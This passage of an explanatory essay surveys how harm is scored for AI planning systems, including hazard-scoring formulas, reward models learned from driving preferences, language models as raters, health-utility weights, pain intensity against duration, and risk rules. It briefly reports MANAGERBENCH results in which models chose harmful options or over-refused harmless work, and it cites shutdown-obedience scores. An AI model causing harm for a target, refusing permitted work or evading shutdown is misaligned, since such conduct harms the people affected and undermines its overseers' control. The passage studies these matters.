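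The alternative is to choose the formula instead of fitting it. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SciHazard*, a different team, score language models' responses to 2,400 hazardous questions from 12 scientific disciplines with

S = H × R × (E + N) / 8

H is the severity of the hazard in the question, from 1 to 5. R is 0 if the model refused and 1 if it answered. E and N both run from 1 to 4. E measures how far someone could carry out what the response describes, and N measures how much danger the response adds to what is already public. An answer with H = 4, E = 3 and N = 1 scores 4 × 1 × (3 + 1)/8 = 2.

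This formula contains value judgements even though it isn't fitted to labels. Level 3 covers serious harm to individuals and level 5 covers catastrophes, so for equally usable responses, the formula treats a catastrophe as only 5/3 as bad as serious harm to an individual. The levels only rank harms, but the formula multiplies them as if they measured how bad each harm is. Its advantage over a fitted score is that critics can see the 5/3 ratio and object to it.

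There is a good argument for rating the parts of harm separately, whoever picks the weights. Three doctoral researchers rated responses to 173 questions, spending about an hour and a half on each. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.811 for E and 0.768 for N, but only 0.568 for a single rating of overall harm. Some of the disagreement about overall harm was therefore about how to combine its parts. Agreement on the final score was 0.832, which is less impressive than it looks because the formula multiplies each expert's ratings by the same severity level.

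### Judging simulated futures

Raters who read a request or an answer have to imagine what happens next. ReQueST (2020) instead shows them simulated outcomes. It first trains a world model on recordings of past behaviour, then uses it to generate sequences of events chosen to be as informative as possible. A person judges these sequences, a reward model learns from the judgements, and the system uses that reward model to generate the next set. People can therefore judge bad outcomes without a real accident having to happen.

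Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, developed a variant called DROPJ and tested it on a car-racing video game. The aim was to cover as much track as possible without driving onto the grass. The procedure has four steps:

1. A world model learns from 600 recorded drives to compress each picture of the track into 32 numbers and to predict the next picture from the driver's action.
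2. A person drives inside this simulation for about five minutes, sometimes going off the road on purpose.
3. The person watches pairs of short clips from those drives and says whether each one is safe. If both are, she also says which is better.
4. The car then drives on the game's real track. It uses the world model to imagine the results of many sequences of actions, picks the sequence that the reward model scores highest, carries out the first few actions and plans again.

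The safety answers help determine μ in the loss, which has the same form as before but uses scores for good driving instead of harm. If only the first clip is safe, μ is 1. If both are safe and the person prefers the first, μ is 0.75. At 0.75 the loss is smallest when the first clip scores ln 3, or about 1.1, more than the second, but at 1 it keeps falling as the gap grows. Training therefore tends to produce wider gaps between safe and unsafe clips than between good and mediocre driving. Kazantzidis and colleagues present this as a theorem that such a reward model prioritises safety. Their argument shows that the safety labels affect the scores more strongly, but it gives no upper bound on how often the car will leave the road.

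An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent with access to the game's own points system spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass while learning and ended with an average of about 2,800 points. In one run of DROPJ, the car averaged 2,086 points over its test drives and never touched the grass. A person took about 66 minutes to answer the 500 questions. When Kazantzidis and colleagues ran ReQueST on the same game, the computer needed more than three minutes to generate each clip, so the user of the best version waited about four hours. An otherwise identical version of DROPJ without the safety questions scored more points but left the road significantly more often. These results come from ten test drives per method in a simple game, and nobody has shown that a person could usefully steer a simulated epidemic for five minutes.

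This design has the structure that Soares proposed: one component predicts and another evaluates. The separation is less clean than it sounds, because the reward model's input is the world model's internal code for a situation, not a picture or a description. If the developers replaced the world model, the old scores would have no meaning, which is de Blanc's problem in a practical form. The rule for unsafe clips also loses information. Two unsafe clips count as equal, so a wheel on the kerb is as bad as a drive into the trees. (A later version, with potholes and other cars, lets the user rank the types of accident.)

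### How scores fail on new cases

A reward model can predict its training labels from a feature that merely accompanies harm. In the racing game, the grass was green and the road was grey. When the experimenters changed only one of these colours, the car drove nearly as well as before, but when they changed both, it drove much worse. Kazantzidis and colleagues think the reward model had linked grey with good and green with bad. The labels could not correct this, because colour and safety went together in every training clip.

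Wording can mislead a score in the same way. SciHazard tested this by adding safety warnings to 200 harmful responses without changing the harmful content. Scores from StrongReject, an earlier method in which a language model scores responses against a set of criteria, fell by 54 per cent on average. A system trained against such a score might still give dangerous answers, with warnings added.

Rare and severe outcomes cause a different problem, because the training data may contain none. Suppose raters have compared outcomes with between 0 and 10 deaths, and always called the one with more deaths worse. A score that adds 1 for each death fits these comparisons perfectly, and so does a score that adds 1 for each death up to 10 and then stays flat. The first score gives plan C an expected harm of 0.001 × 1,000 = 1, the same as the single certain death in plan A. The second gives it 0.001 ×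 10 = 0.01, a hundredth of plan A's expected harm. More comparisons between outcomes with 10 or fewer deaths wouldn't show which score is right.

World models make this worse because they learn from recorded data. Kazantzidis and colleagues advise including past failures and controlled accidents in the recordings. For real catastrophes, such as a car going over a cliff, they suggest treating situations close to the cliff as unsafe. That may keep the car away from the edge, but the score still won't reflect how bad the fall would be, and a council needs to know that when every plan carries some risk.

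Even with good data, raters may judge the text itself rather than what it would lead to. In another of SciHazard's tests, the developers changed critical values in the 200 responses so that the procedures would no longer work. The responses looked as alarming as before but were less dangerous. A language model that gave each response a harm rating hardly changed its scores. SciHazard's method, which checks each response against a list of requirements based on retrieved evidence, lowered its scores by 27 per cent.

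Listing effects helps only if the list is right. SafetyAnalyst failed on a request for a post persuading parents to feed honey to babies under a year old because it didn't list the physical harm to the babies, and no choice of weights could have corrected that omission. Simulation clips have a similar limit, because a rater who sees only 20 steps of a car's driving can't take into account a crash on step 21.

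### Language models as raters

Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, so developers increasingly use language models to produce them. Language models may have supplied some of the labels used to fit SafetyAnalyst's weights. In SciHazard, three language models vote on the severity of each question, and human experts decide only after a tie or a refusal.

How well they replace people depends on the question. SciHazard measures agreement with a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

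| Who is compared with the experts | How usable the response is (E) | How much danger it adds (N) |
|---|---|---|
| Another expert | 0.820 | 0.775 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a checklist or web search | 0.764 | 0.722 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked directly | 0.548 | 0.397 |

With help, the model agreed with the experts almost as closely as they agreed with one another. But these are mostly factual questions about whether instructions would work and whether the information is already public. The table doesn't show that a language model would agree with people about how bad a death or a year of pain is. Nor does SciHazard's headline result, that its final scores match the experts' scores 90 per cent better than the best rival method's do. The developers calculated the experts' final scores with their own formula, so the test doesn't check the formula.

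Language models and people also differ on forecasts. Li, Pyatkin and colleagues asked 126 people to check samples of the listed effects. These reviewers found only 54 per cent of the harmful effects predicted by the small model plausible, compared with 76 per cent of the people and groups it said might be affected. SafetyAnalyst still classified most requests correctly, so a system can sort requests well while predicting many implausible consequences.

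It also matters whether developers ask a model for a judgement or infer one from its choices. *MANAGERBENCH* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) gave models the role of a manager who can meet a target by a method that harms people, or miss it and harm nobody. In a second set of cases, the method harmed only cheap objects such as furniture. When asked directly how harmful the options were, the models gave answers that matched people's. But when choosing, GPT-4o took the harmless option in only 44 per cent of the cases involving people. Claude Sonnet 4 took it in 96 per cent, but it also failed to choose the productive option in 87 per cent of the cases involving objects. The direct ratings are the better source, because a harm score fitted to GPT-4o's choices would give too little weight to injuries, and one fitted to Claude Sonnet 4's would treat a broken chair as almost as bad as an injured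 worker.

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found further differences in choices between gambles for money, testing mainly a small model, Qwen3-4B. When the model reasoned before answering, it came close to maximising the average payoff. It treated a 5 per cent chance as roughly 5 per cent and gave losses little more weight than gains, whereas people typically overweight small chances and dislike losses more than they like equal gains. But it strongly preferred known odds to unknown ones. Telling it to feel even mild fear stopped it from gambling at all, a much more extreme change than fear causes in people.

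If the same pattern held for health, a language model's answers to standard-gamble questions wouldn't need the correction for small probabilities that human answers may need, and applying it would introduce an error. A developer who asked the model to answer as a frightened patient would probably get exaggerated answers. We would use language models to check facts and suggest effects that people may have overlooked, but have human raters judge how bad those effects are, at least until someone has directly compared the models' judgments with the raters'.

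### Why held-out accuracy is weak proof

Developers usually test a reward model by training it on some of the comparisons and counting how often it correctly predicts the rest. This *held-out accuracy* shows when a model has merely memorised its training data, but it is much weaker evidence that the scores measure harm.

Accuracy depends only on which of two outcomes scores higher. Expected harm also depends on how far apart the scores are, which accuracy doesn't test. Accuracy also counts every comparison equally. If 10 of 10,000 test comparisons involve mass deaths, a model that gets all 10 wrong can still be 99.9 per cent accurate.

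SafetyAnalyst shuffled its severity labels at random, so that a minor effect could be labeled as a catastrophe and vice versa. F1 fell from 90.9 to 90.7 on one test set and rose from 88.8 to 89.1 on another. F1 on these test sets therefore hardly measures whether a score takes severity into account.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) reports a different gap between predicting choices and understanding them. Zhou and Ackerman asked seven language models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, to choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving a number of people from one country or another, or adopting one of two policies. They fitted a probit scale to each model's choices in each of four subject areas. The 28 scales predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944, and none fell below 0.889.

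The next experiment tested whether these preferences affected the models' other work. The models wrote essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on technical failures, supposedly for a competition. The instructions said that if the text won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own scale. Three other language models then judged pairs of texts without knowing which outcome was at stake.

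| What differed between the two texts | How often the judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| An instruction to make a strong effort, against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, against none | 40.5% |

The 51.2 per cent is indistinguishable from chance, and no model showed a reliable effect on any of the four tasks. The other rows show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could tell the difference. Larger differences in fitted utility didn't produce an effect either, and the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better writing than having nothing at stake.

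Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most capable models, and a fictional sponsor may be a poor incentive. The harmful outcomes did lower the quality of the texts, possibly because training had taught the models to avoid such causes. The judges also tended to prefer longer texts, though that can't explain why the favoured outcomes had no effect.

All of these are the language models' own preferences, not human preferences or the models' predictions of them, so the experiment gives no reason to think that people are indifferent to outcomes they say they care about. A harm score fitted to human judgements also doesn't need to motivate anybody. The experiment's warning about inference still applies to such a score, because a scale can predict nearly every answer to one kind of question and fail to predict behaviour in a different setting. If raters compare short descriptions in a survey, high accuracy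 on more survey questions is weak evidence that the score captures what they would care about if the outcome happened to them.

The held-out choices were also easier to predict than they might seem. A scale of this kind gives each outcome its own number, so it can predict choices only between outcomes it has already scored, including pairings it hasn't seen. The council needs scores for outcomes that nobody has rated. A developer should therefore hold out whole categories, for example by training on illnesses and testing on floods, and should include many severe cases. The test should also include questions about how many cases of one harm are as bad as one case of another, to check the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order. The altered racetracks were a small test on unfamiliar cases. They showed that the reward model relied on colour, which more clips of grey roads and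 green grass could not have shown.

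## Weighing the intensity of suffering against its duration

A reward model can learn that a week of severe pain is worse than a day of it, but someone still has to decide how much worse. Health economists usually multiply a severity weight by duration, so ten years at a weight of 0.1 count the same as two years at 0.5. This rule works fairly well for back pain but is much harder to defend for torture.

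### Weight times time

Pliskin, Shepard and Weinstein (1980), in *Utility Functions for Life Years and Health Status*, worked out when the rule follows from a person's preferences. They considered patients with heart or kidney disease, who may have to choose between living longer and living better. If a patient's preferences meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, two of the QALY conditions mentioned earlier determine most of the formula.

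Under *utility independence*, if she would accept at most a 20 per cent risk of death to avoid ten years of back pain, she must accept at most 20 per cent to avoid thirty. Under *constant proportional trade-off*, if ten years with back pain are as good as eight healthy years, thirty must be as good as 24. Together the conditions give

U(Q, T) = [T × W(Q)]^r

Here T is the number of years, W(Q) is the time trade-off weight of health state Q, with full health at 1, and r describes her attitude to risks over length of life. When r is 1, the formula reduces to weight times time. If r is 0.5, a state with a time trade-off weight of 0.64 has a standard-gamble weight of √0.64 = 0.8, so the two methods can give different weights even when a person's answers are consistent.

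Bleichrodt and Johannesson (1997), in *The Validity of QALYs*, tested both conditions on 172 students in Stockholm and Rotterdam, using two states based on back pain and rheumatism. Time trade-off weights hardly changed when the period rose from ten years to thirty (0.590 and 0.589 for the worse state, 0.795 and 0.784 for the better one). Standard-gamble weights fell significantly for both states, from about 0.90 to 0.85 for the better one. The students would take a bigger risk of death to escape thirty years of pain than to escape ten, which violates utility independence.

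Individual answers were less consistent than the averages. Only 23 per cent of students gave exactly the same time trade-off weight for both periods, and 13 per cent gave the same standard-gamble weight. Allowing for students' uncertainty about their own preferences raised these figures to 90 and 76 per cent. But the allowance was generous, since for most students it treated two time trade-off weights as equal if they differed by up to 0.15.

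Other evidence is mixed. Attema and colleagues report that time trade-off weights often change with the period, though in no consistent direction. Some earlier studies cited by Bleichrodt and Johannesson found that people refuse to give up any time when the period is short. According to *Understanding decision-making strategies in discrete choice experiment tasks when valuing health states* (2026), researchers also dispute whether respondents multiply health by time. Multiplying the two is a reasonable approximation for moderate illness over decades, but none of this evidence covers extreme suffering that lasts only an hour.

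### Pain as people remember it

Multiplying the intensity of suffering by its duration assumes that suffering adds up. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) illustrate the idea with a course of painful daily injections, in which having nine is worse than having seven by the pain of the extra two. On this view, more pain at the end of an episode can only make the episode worse, but people who look back on pain often judge otherwise.

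Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, asked 32 male students to keep one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In another trial, the students did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to about 15 °C. The order of the trials varied. On a discomfort scale from 0 to 14, the students averaged about 8.4 after 60 seconds in both trials, and 2.65 points less by the end of the longer one. When asked which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one. In a second experiment without the discomfort scale, 24 of 37 did.

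Most of the students knew which trial had lasted longer, but they remembered that trial as less uncomfortable overall. Kahneman and colleagues call the choice to repeat the longer trial a mistake. They doubt that anyone offered a towel after 60 seconds would have kept a hand in the water.

Their explanation is the *peak-end rule*, under which people remember an episode as roughly as bad as the average of its worst and last moments. The same pattern appears when people judge someone else's pain, as raters do. In an earlier study they describe, participants read discomfort ratings supposedly recorded every five minutes and judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8. The longer series has a higher total (19 against 15) but a lower average of peak and end (6 against 8).

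Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tried to use the effect in a hospital. In a randomly chosen half of 682 colonoscopies, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. This lowered pain in the final minutes from 2.5 to 1.7 on a ten-point scale. These patients later rated the whole procedure 4.4 out of 10 for discomfort, compared with 4.9 in the other group.

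The evidence that people neglect duration is stronger than the evidence that they give special weight to peaks and ends. In the colonoscopy trial, remembered discomfort correlated at 0.56 with average pain, 0.44 with peak pain, 0.33 with final pain and 0.10 with duration. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results and found that the peak-end average predicted people's later judgements about as well as the overall average did, while duration had almost no effect. The peak-end effect also seems to fade within weeks, according to *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (2026).

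Suppose a rater remembers pain by its average intensity. If ten minutes of pain at 8 are followed by twenty minutes at 2, the average falls from 8 to 4, while the total rises from 80 to 120. A harm score fitted to her memories would reward a hospital for adding the twenty minutes. The addition might benefit patients, because the memory lasts longer than the procedure and a milder memory might make them more likely to return for screening. But the trial gives only weak support for that benefit. Return rates were 53 per cent with the added time and 48 per cent without it, a difference that became significant only after adjustment for the patients' histories.

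Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, objects that a doctor who prolongs pain without telling the patient fails to respect her autonomy, and that telling her might spoil the effect on her memory. A score should therefore count the pain and any bad memory of it as separate harms. Researchers can measure the pain by collecting ratings while it lasts and adding them up, but this requires knowing how much worse a rating of 8 is than a rating of 2.

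### Where the scale runs out

Disability weights stop at 1, but QALY weights can go below zero for states worse than death. *Is episodic future thinking effective in mitigating the influence of time preference* (2025) describes how interviewers obtain the negative values. If a respondent would rather die at once than spend ten years in a state, the interviewer adds ten healthy years before it and asks how many healthy years alone would be as good as the whole twenty. If she answers four, the ten bad years offset six healthy ones, so the state has a utility of −0.6. She can't answer less than zero, so no state can score below −1.

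Estimates near the bottom of the scale also depend heavily on the method of analysis. In *Immediate Death*, Pullenayegum, Jonker and colleagues (2025) analysed choices that 970 people in Trinidad and Tobago made between lives of different length and quality. They estimated in four ways the utility of the worst state in a standard questionnaire, in which every problem is at its most severe level. Subtracting each utility from 1 gives a harm weight.

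| | Immediate death has utility 0 | Living for no time has utility 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 0.66 | 2.03 |
| Later years count less | 1.21 | 1.54 |

In theory the two columns should match, since someone who dies immediately lives for no further time. But respondents disliked the words "immediate death" more than the theory predicts. In one analysis the worst state is clearly better than being dead, while in another each year in it cancels more than a year of full health. Pullenayegum and colleagues prefer the 1.54 because it is closest to the 1.61 from a separate set of interviews, which have the floor just described.

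Few of the people who supply these weights have experienced extreme pain, and ratings from those who have may understate it. In *Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain* (2019), Andrés Gómez-Emilsson argues that each extra point on a ten-point pain scale multiplies the intensity instead of adding a fixed amount. If each point tripled the intensity, a 10 would be 3⁵ = 243 times as intense as a 5, and an hour at 10 would be as bad as about ten days at 5.

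Part of his evidence is an online survey in which people named their worst experiences and estimated how many times more intense the worst was than the second worst. Some gave very large ratios. Older laboratory work by S. S. Stevens also supports his view. When people assign numbers in proportion to how strong a sensation feels, the numbers usually rise faster than their ratings on a fixed scale.

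Both findings compare one kind of report with another, so neither shows which kind matches the pain people felt. Someone who calls a kidney stone "a hundred times worse" than a broken arm may just mean it was much worse, and she is comparing two memories. There is also contrary evidence from 1983, when Donald Price and colleagues found that people's marks on a line predicted how they judged the ratios between painful levels of heat. This suggests that the marks were already roughly proportional to felt pain. But researchers cannot ethically test pain at the top of the scale, where the proposal matters most. A developer can at least calculate the score under both assumptions and check whether the choice of plan changes.

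### From torture to a trivial pain in 50 steps

The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin developed arguments that put pressure on any trade between intensity and time. Start with an hour of torture. Two hours of pain that is 10 per cent milder seem worse, and four hours of pain 10 per cent milder again seem worse still. Each step multiplies intensity by 0.9 and duration by 2, so their product grows by a factor of 1.8. (The later steps require an imaginary person who can live for as long as necessary.)

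| Step | Intensity (torture = 1) | Duration | Intensity × hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 hour | 1 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 43 days | 357 |
| 25 | 0.07 | 3,800 years | 2.4 million |
| 50 | 0.005 | 128 billion years | 5.8 trillion |

If every step makes things worse, and "worse than" is transitive, then the trivial pain in the last row is worse than the hour of torture. Many people find this impossible to believe. Multiplying intensity by duration gives an even starker result, because just over eight days of the trivial pain at this intensity would match the torture. If torture were a million times as intense as the trivial pain, matching it would take 114 years. A steeper intensity scale increases the time required, but a long enough trivial pain would still match the torture.

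One reply is to accept the conclusion. Nobody can picture 128 billion years, and there is independent reason to distrust people's sense of duration. Kahneman and colleagues describe a study in which colonoscopies lasted from 4 to 69 minutes, and the length made no significant difference to how patients remembered them. But a council using the score would then have to allow an hour of torture to spare someone a long enough period of slight discomfort. The same arithmetic applies when many people each suffer a small harm.

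Another reply is to give severe suffering *lexical priority*, so that no amount of milder pain can outweigh any amount of it. The chain must then break at some step. If it breaks after step 20, a second of pain at that intensity is worse than a billion years of pain only 10 per cent milder. Defenders can answer that pain changes in kind once a person can think of nothing else and would do anything to stop it, and that there is no exact point where this change happens. That makes the break less arbitrary, but someone who programs a score still has to choose a threshold.

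Rachels and Temkin themselves question transitivity. On their view, each step can be worse than the one before without the last being worse than the first. This fits most people's reactions better than the other replies do, but no score could represent such a ranking, because numbers are always transitive. A person who ranked outcomes this way could also be led through the cycle of losing trades described earlier. A council choosing among all 51 outcomes might find that none was the least bad.

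### Why lexical priority needs more than one number

Suppose a single score adds s for each hour of severe suffering and m for each hour of mild pain. If m is positive, however small, more than s/m hours of mild pain score worse than one hour of severe suffering. This follows from the *Archimedean property* of the real numbers: adding any positive number to itself enough times gives a total larger than any other number.

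A designer could make each extra hour of mild pain count for less, so that the total never reaches s, the harm of one hour of severe pain. But when the score averages over probabilities, mild pain can still outweigh a chance of severe pain. A probability p of the severe hour contributes only p × s, which is less than the harm of mild pain that is certain to happen if p is small enough. The continuity condition of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires such trade-offs, so anyone who wants severe pain to take strict priority over mild pain has to reject that condition.

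Even without probabilities, no single score can rank outcomes by severe suffering first and use mild pain only to break ties, as the economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 for amounts that vary continuously. Each amount of severe suffering would need its own interval of scores to rank the possible amounts of mild pain. These intervals couldn't overlap, so each would contain a fraction that no other interval did. But there are more possible amounts of severe suffering than there are fractions, so such a score can't exist.

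A *vector*, or ordered list of numbers, solves the problem. We can write each outcome as (hours of severe suffering, hours of mild pain) and compare the second numbers only if the first are equal. Then (1, 0) is worse than (0, 1,000,000), and (1, 5) is worse than (1, 3). If outcomes are uncertain, we average each number separately before comparing. Benavoli and colleagues propose scores of this kind for AI systems that must obey an instruction to shut down. Obeying comes first in the list, so no amount of success at a task can make up for evading the instruction.

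Forecasts almost never tie exactly. If one plan has 0.00031 expected hours of severe suffering and another has 0.00032, the council would have to choose the first even if it caused everyone an extra year of mild pain. Treating small differences as ties would avoid this, but it can produce a cycle. Suppose differences of up to 0.1 severe hours count as ties, and compare X = (0, 3), Y = (0.08, 2) and Z = (0.16, 1). X is worse than Y, and Y is worse than Z, because of their mild pain. But Z is worse than X because it has 0.16 more severe hours, too many to count as a tie. The council could avoid the cycle by using the vector only to report severe suffering separately and deciding for itself how much to accept.

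### Whether happiness can make up for suffering

A score that counts happiness as well needs an exchange rate between the two. A simple version is

H = S − kB

where S is total suffering, B is total happiness on the same scale of intensity times time, and k is how much a unit of happiness offsets. If k is 1, the two are symmetrical. If k is 0, only suffering counts.

Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that suffering is a direct appeal for help, while there is no similar call to make a contented person happier. Many people would also refuse to endure a minute of the worst torture in return for any number of happy years. But this refusal doesn't show that k is below 1, because the worst pains may be far more intense than the best pleasures, in which case symmetrical weights would already count them for more. Raters may also dislike losing what they have more than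 they like gaining the same amount, which would appear as an asymmetry in their answers.

The main argument against a low k is that it can make killing someone painlessly count as an improvement. Suppose a resident's next 40 years would contain 4 units of suffering and 36 of happiness. Killing her painlessly changes H by −4 + 36k, which counts as a harm only if k is more than 1/9. With k at 0, plan C's rare disaster would improve the score if the deaths were painless, because it would prevent all the town's future suffering. The philosopher R. N. Smart made this objection to Popper in 1958, using the example of a ruler who could destroy humanity painlessly. Someone who wants a low k can avoid this result by counting death as a harm in its own right, as DALYs do. They then have to decide how much suffering a death is equivalent to, which can't be derived from a theory based on suffering alone.

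### Harm that comes later

Discounting means giving a harm less weight the later it happens. At a constant rate r, a harm t years away is multiplied by e^(−rt), so a loss that continues for T years counts as

(1 − e^(−rT)) / r

years instead of T. At 3 per cent, a common rate in health economics, the 40 years lost to a death count as 23.3. Plan D's losses all fall within the first year, so they hardly change. The weight at which plan D ties with the other plans therefore falls from 0.04 to about 0.024, and with the 2010 weight of 0.031 plan D moves from the least harmful plan to the most harmful.

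People discount their own futures, sometimes steeply. Pullenayegum and colleagues estimated a rate of 23 per cent a year from their respondents' choices. At that rate, a year of illness ten years away counts about a tenth as much as one now. This rate describes impatience, which people often regret. Frank Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" in 1928, and the same objection applies to pain, since a toothache in 2060 will hurt as much as one today. At 3 per cent a year, one death now counts about as much as three million deaths in 500 years' time.

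Two arguments for discounting don't depend on impatience. The first is that later harms may never happen, but the world model's probabilities should already include that, so discounting for it would count it twice. The second is that if a health service could invest its budget at 3 per cent and save more lives next year, and next year's lives counted the same, it would always do better to wait and would never save anyone. This is a serious problem for budgets, but the council can deal with it by comparing "spend now" and "invest and spend later" as separate plans, counting the people who die in the meantime. Turner and colleagues report that the Global Burden of Disease study stopped discounting with its 2010 edition, while economic evaluations often still discount, following national guidelines.

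Discounting can also seem to solve the problem of the 50 steps, but the result depends on when the torture starts. At 3 per cent a year, an endless pain counts as only about 33 years of pain (1/0.03), so a trivial pain with 0.005 of torture's intensity can never add up to a year of torture that starts today. If the trivial pain starts today and the torture starts in 60 years, the endless trivial pain scores worse, although the torture would hurt just as much.

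## Combining outcomes of different probability

Once each outcome has a harm score, the scores of a plan's likely and unlikely outcomes still have to be combined. Plans A, B and C all have an expected harm of one death, but many people would not call them equally bad. A council that especially dislikes plan C's small chance of losing the whole town must either replace the average with another rule or score the loss of the town as more harmful than 1,000 separate deaths.

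### The case for averaging

Suppose two plans have the same outcome if a storm closes the hospital and differ only if it stays open. The *sure-thing principle*, Savage's version of the independence condition, requires the council to compare the plans as if the hospital will stay open. This is hard to dispute, since the choice makes no difference if the hospital closes. Anyone who accepts the principle and the theorem's other conditions must rank plans by an average.

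Another argument appeals to the long run. A national health service makes thousands of unrelated decisions, and if it always takes the plan with the lowest expected harm, total harm will very probably be lower than under a different rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that arguments of this kind have lost some of their popularity. They are weakest for rare disasters. If 1,000 towns all adopted plan C, the number of towns destroyed would vary as much as the number of deaths under plan B, which is often zero and often two or more. Even 1,000 decisions would not reliably bring the total close to its average, and once everyone in a town has died, no later decisions there can offset the loss.

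### Allais's two choices

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described two choices that most people make in a way no average can reproduce. We can present both choices as a draw from 100 tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safer option | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| First choice, riskier option | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |
| Second choice, safer option | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
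| Second choice, riskier option | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |

Most people take the riskier option in the first choice and the safer one in the second, which violates the sure-thing principle. Within each choice, tickets 12–100 pay the same under either option, so by that principle they should not affect the decision. The payoffs for the remaining tickets are the same in both choices.

Suppose winning nothing has a utility of 0, winning $1 million has a utility of a, and winning $5 million has a utility of b. The first preference requires 0.10b > 0.11a. The second requires a > 0.89a + 0.10b, which simplifies to 0.11a > 0.10b. No values of a and b satisfy both. The same pattern can arise with harm, for example if someone would pay far more to cut a risk of death from 1 per cent to zero than from 90 per cent to 89.

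Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Risk and Rationality* lists three ways to respond: call the preferences irrational, redescribe the outcomes so that an average fits the preferences, or give up the average. The redescription usually involves regret. Someone who draws ticket 1 after turning down a guaranteed million gets nothing and also blames herself, which is worse than just getting nothing. A harm score can account for this if the description of an outcome includes what the council turned down. But almost any set of choices will fit an average if we're free to invent differences between the outcomes.

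The philosopher Lara Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, abandons the average. In her example, a man can keep a dull job with a utility of 4 or join a start-up. The start-up has a 20 per cent chance of a utility of 1, a 50 per cent chance of 4, a 29 per cent chance of 6 and a 1 per cent chance of 7, which averages 4.01. We can also build up this average in steps. He is certain of at least 1, has an 80 per cent chance of at least 3 more, a 30 per cent chance of a further 2, and a 1 per cent chance of a final 1.

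Buchak replaces each of these chances p with r(p), where the *risk function* r expresses how much he cares about benefits that he may not get. If r(p) = p², the start-up is worth

1 + 0.8² × 3 + 0.3² × 2 + 0.01² × 1 = 3.10

so he keeps the dull job. If r(p) = p, we get the ordinary average back. The same squared function accommodates Allais's choices. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for the three prizes, the riskier option wins the first choice by 0.020 to 0.012, and the safer option wins the second by 1 to 0.990.

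The best argument for a separate risk function is that people can avoid a gamble for different reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup to a coin toss between none and two. One can't tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but wants to be sure of getting some coffee. An average of utilities can represent both preferences only if the second cup is worth less than the first to each drinker, which isn't true of the one who wants certainty. Curved utilities also have trouble explaining everyday caution. The economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that anyone who maximises expected utility and would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 at every level of wealth must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, however large.

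The main objection is that such a person may not stick to her own plans. Suppose someone with the squared risk function faces Allais's second choice and intends to take the safe million. Before committing, she learns that her ticket is one of the first 11. The riskier option is now a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million, which is worth (10/11)² × 2 = 1.65 to her, while the million is worth 1, so she switches to the plan she had rejected. If she foresees this, she may even pay not to hear about her ticket. Buchak argues that no argument of this kind shows that only expected utility is rational, and one common reply is that a sensible person can make a plan and keep to it. That reply works for a council with a written policy, but it is less help with a machine that recalculates its score after every few actions, as the car in the racing experiment did, because the machine will switch unless its designers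 prevent it.

### How other rules rank plans A, B and C

The last column below gives the number of certain deaths that would score the same as plan C.

| Rule | A | B | C | Certain deaths as bad as C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Risk-weighted deaths, with r(p) = p² | 1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Average deaths in the worst 1 per cent of cases | 1 | 4.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Expected squared deaths | 1 | 2.0 | 1,000 | 32 |
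| Chance of any death | 100% | 63% | 0.1% | None |

With r(p) = p², the risk-weighted figure is the average of the worse of two independent draws. For plan C, the chance that at least one of two draws is the disaster is 1 − 0.999², or about 0.002, so the risk-weighted figure is about two deaths. A council that uses this rule gives an unlikely disaster about twice the weight that a council using the plain average would.

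The third row is a *tail measure*, which bankers call expected shortfall: the average number of deaths in the worst 1 per cent of cases. Under plan C, that 1 per cent consists of the disaster, which has a probability of 0.1 per cent and kills 1,000 people, and 0.9 per cent in which nobody dies, so the average is 0.001 × 1,000 / 0.01 = 100. Under plan B, five or more people die in 0.36 per cent of cases, with an average of 5.19 deaths, and cases with exactly four deaths make up the other 0.64 per cent. The average is therefore 0.36 × 5.19 + 0.64 × 4 = 4.4.

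A council that minimised this measure would let 99 people die for certain to avoid plan C. It would also ignore everything outside the worst 1 per cent. A plan with a 1 per cent chance of one death and no other risk scores 1, the same as plan A, although its expected deaths are a hundredth of plan A's. A tail measure therefore makes more sense as an addition to expected harm, or as a limit, than as the whole score.

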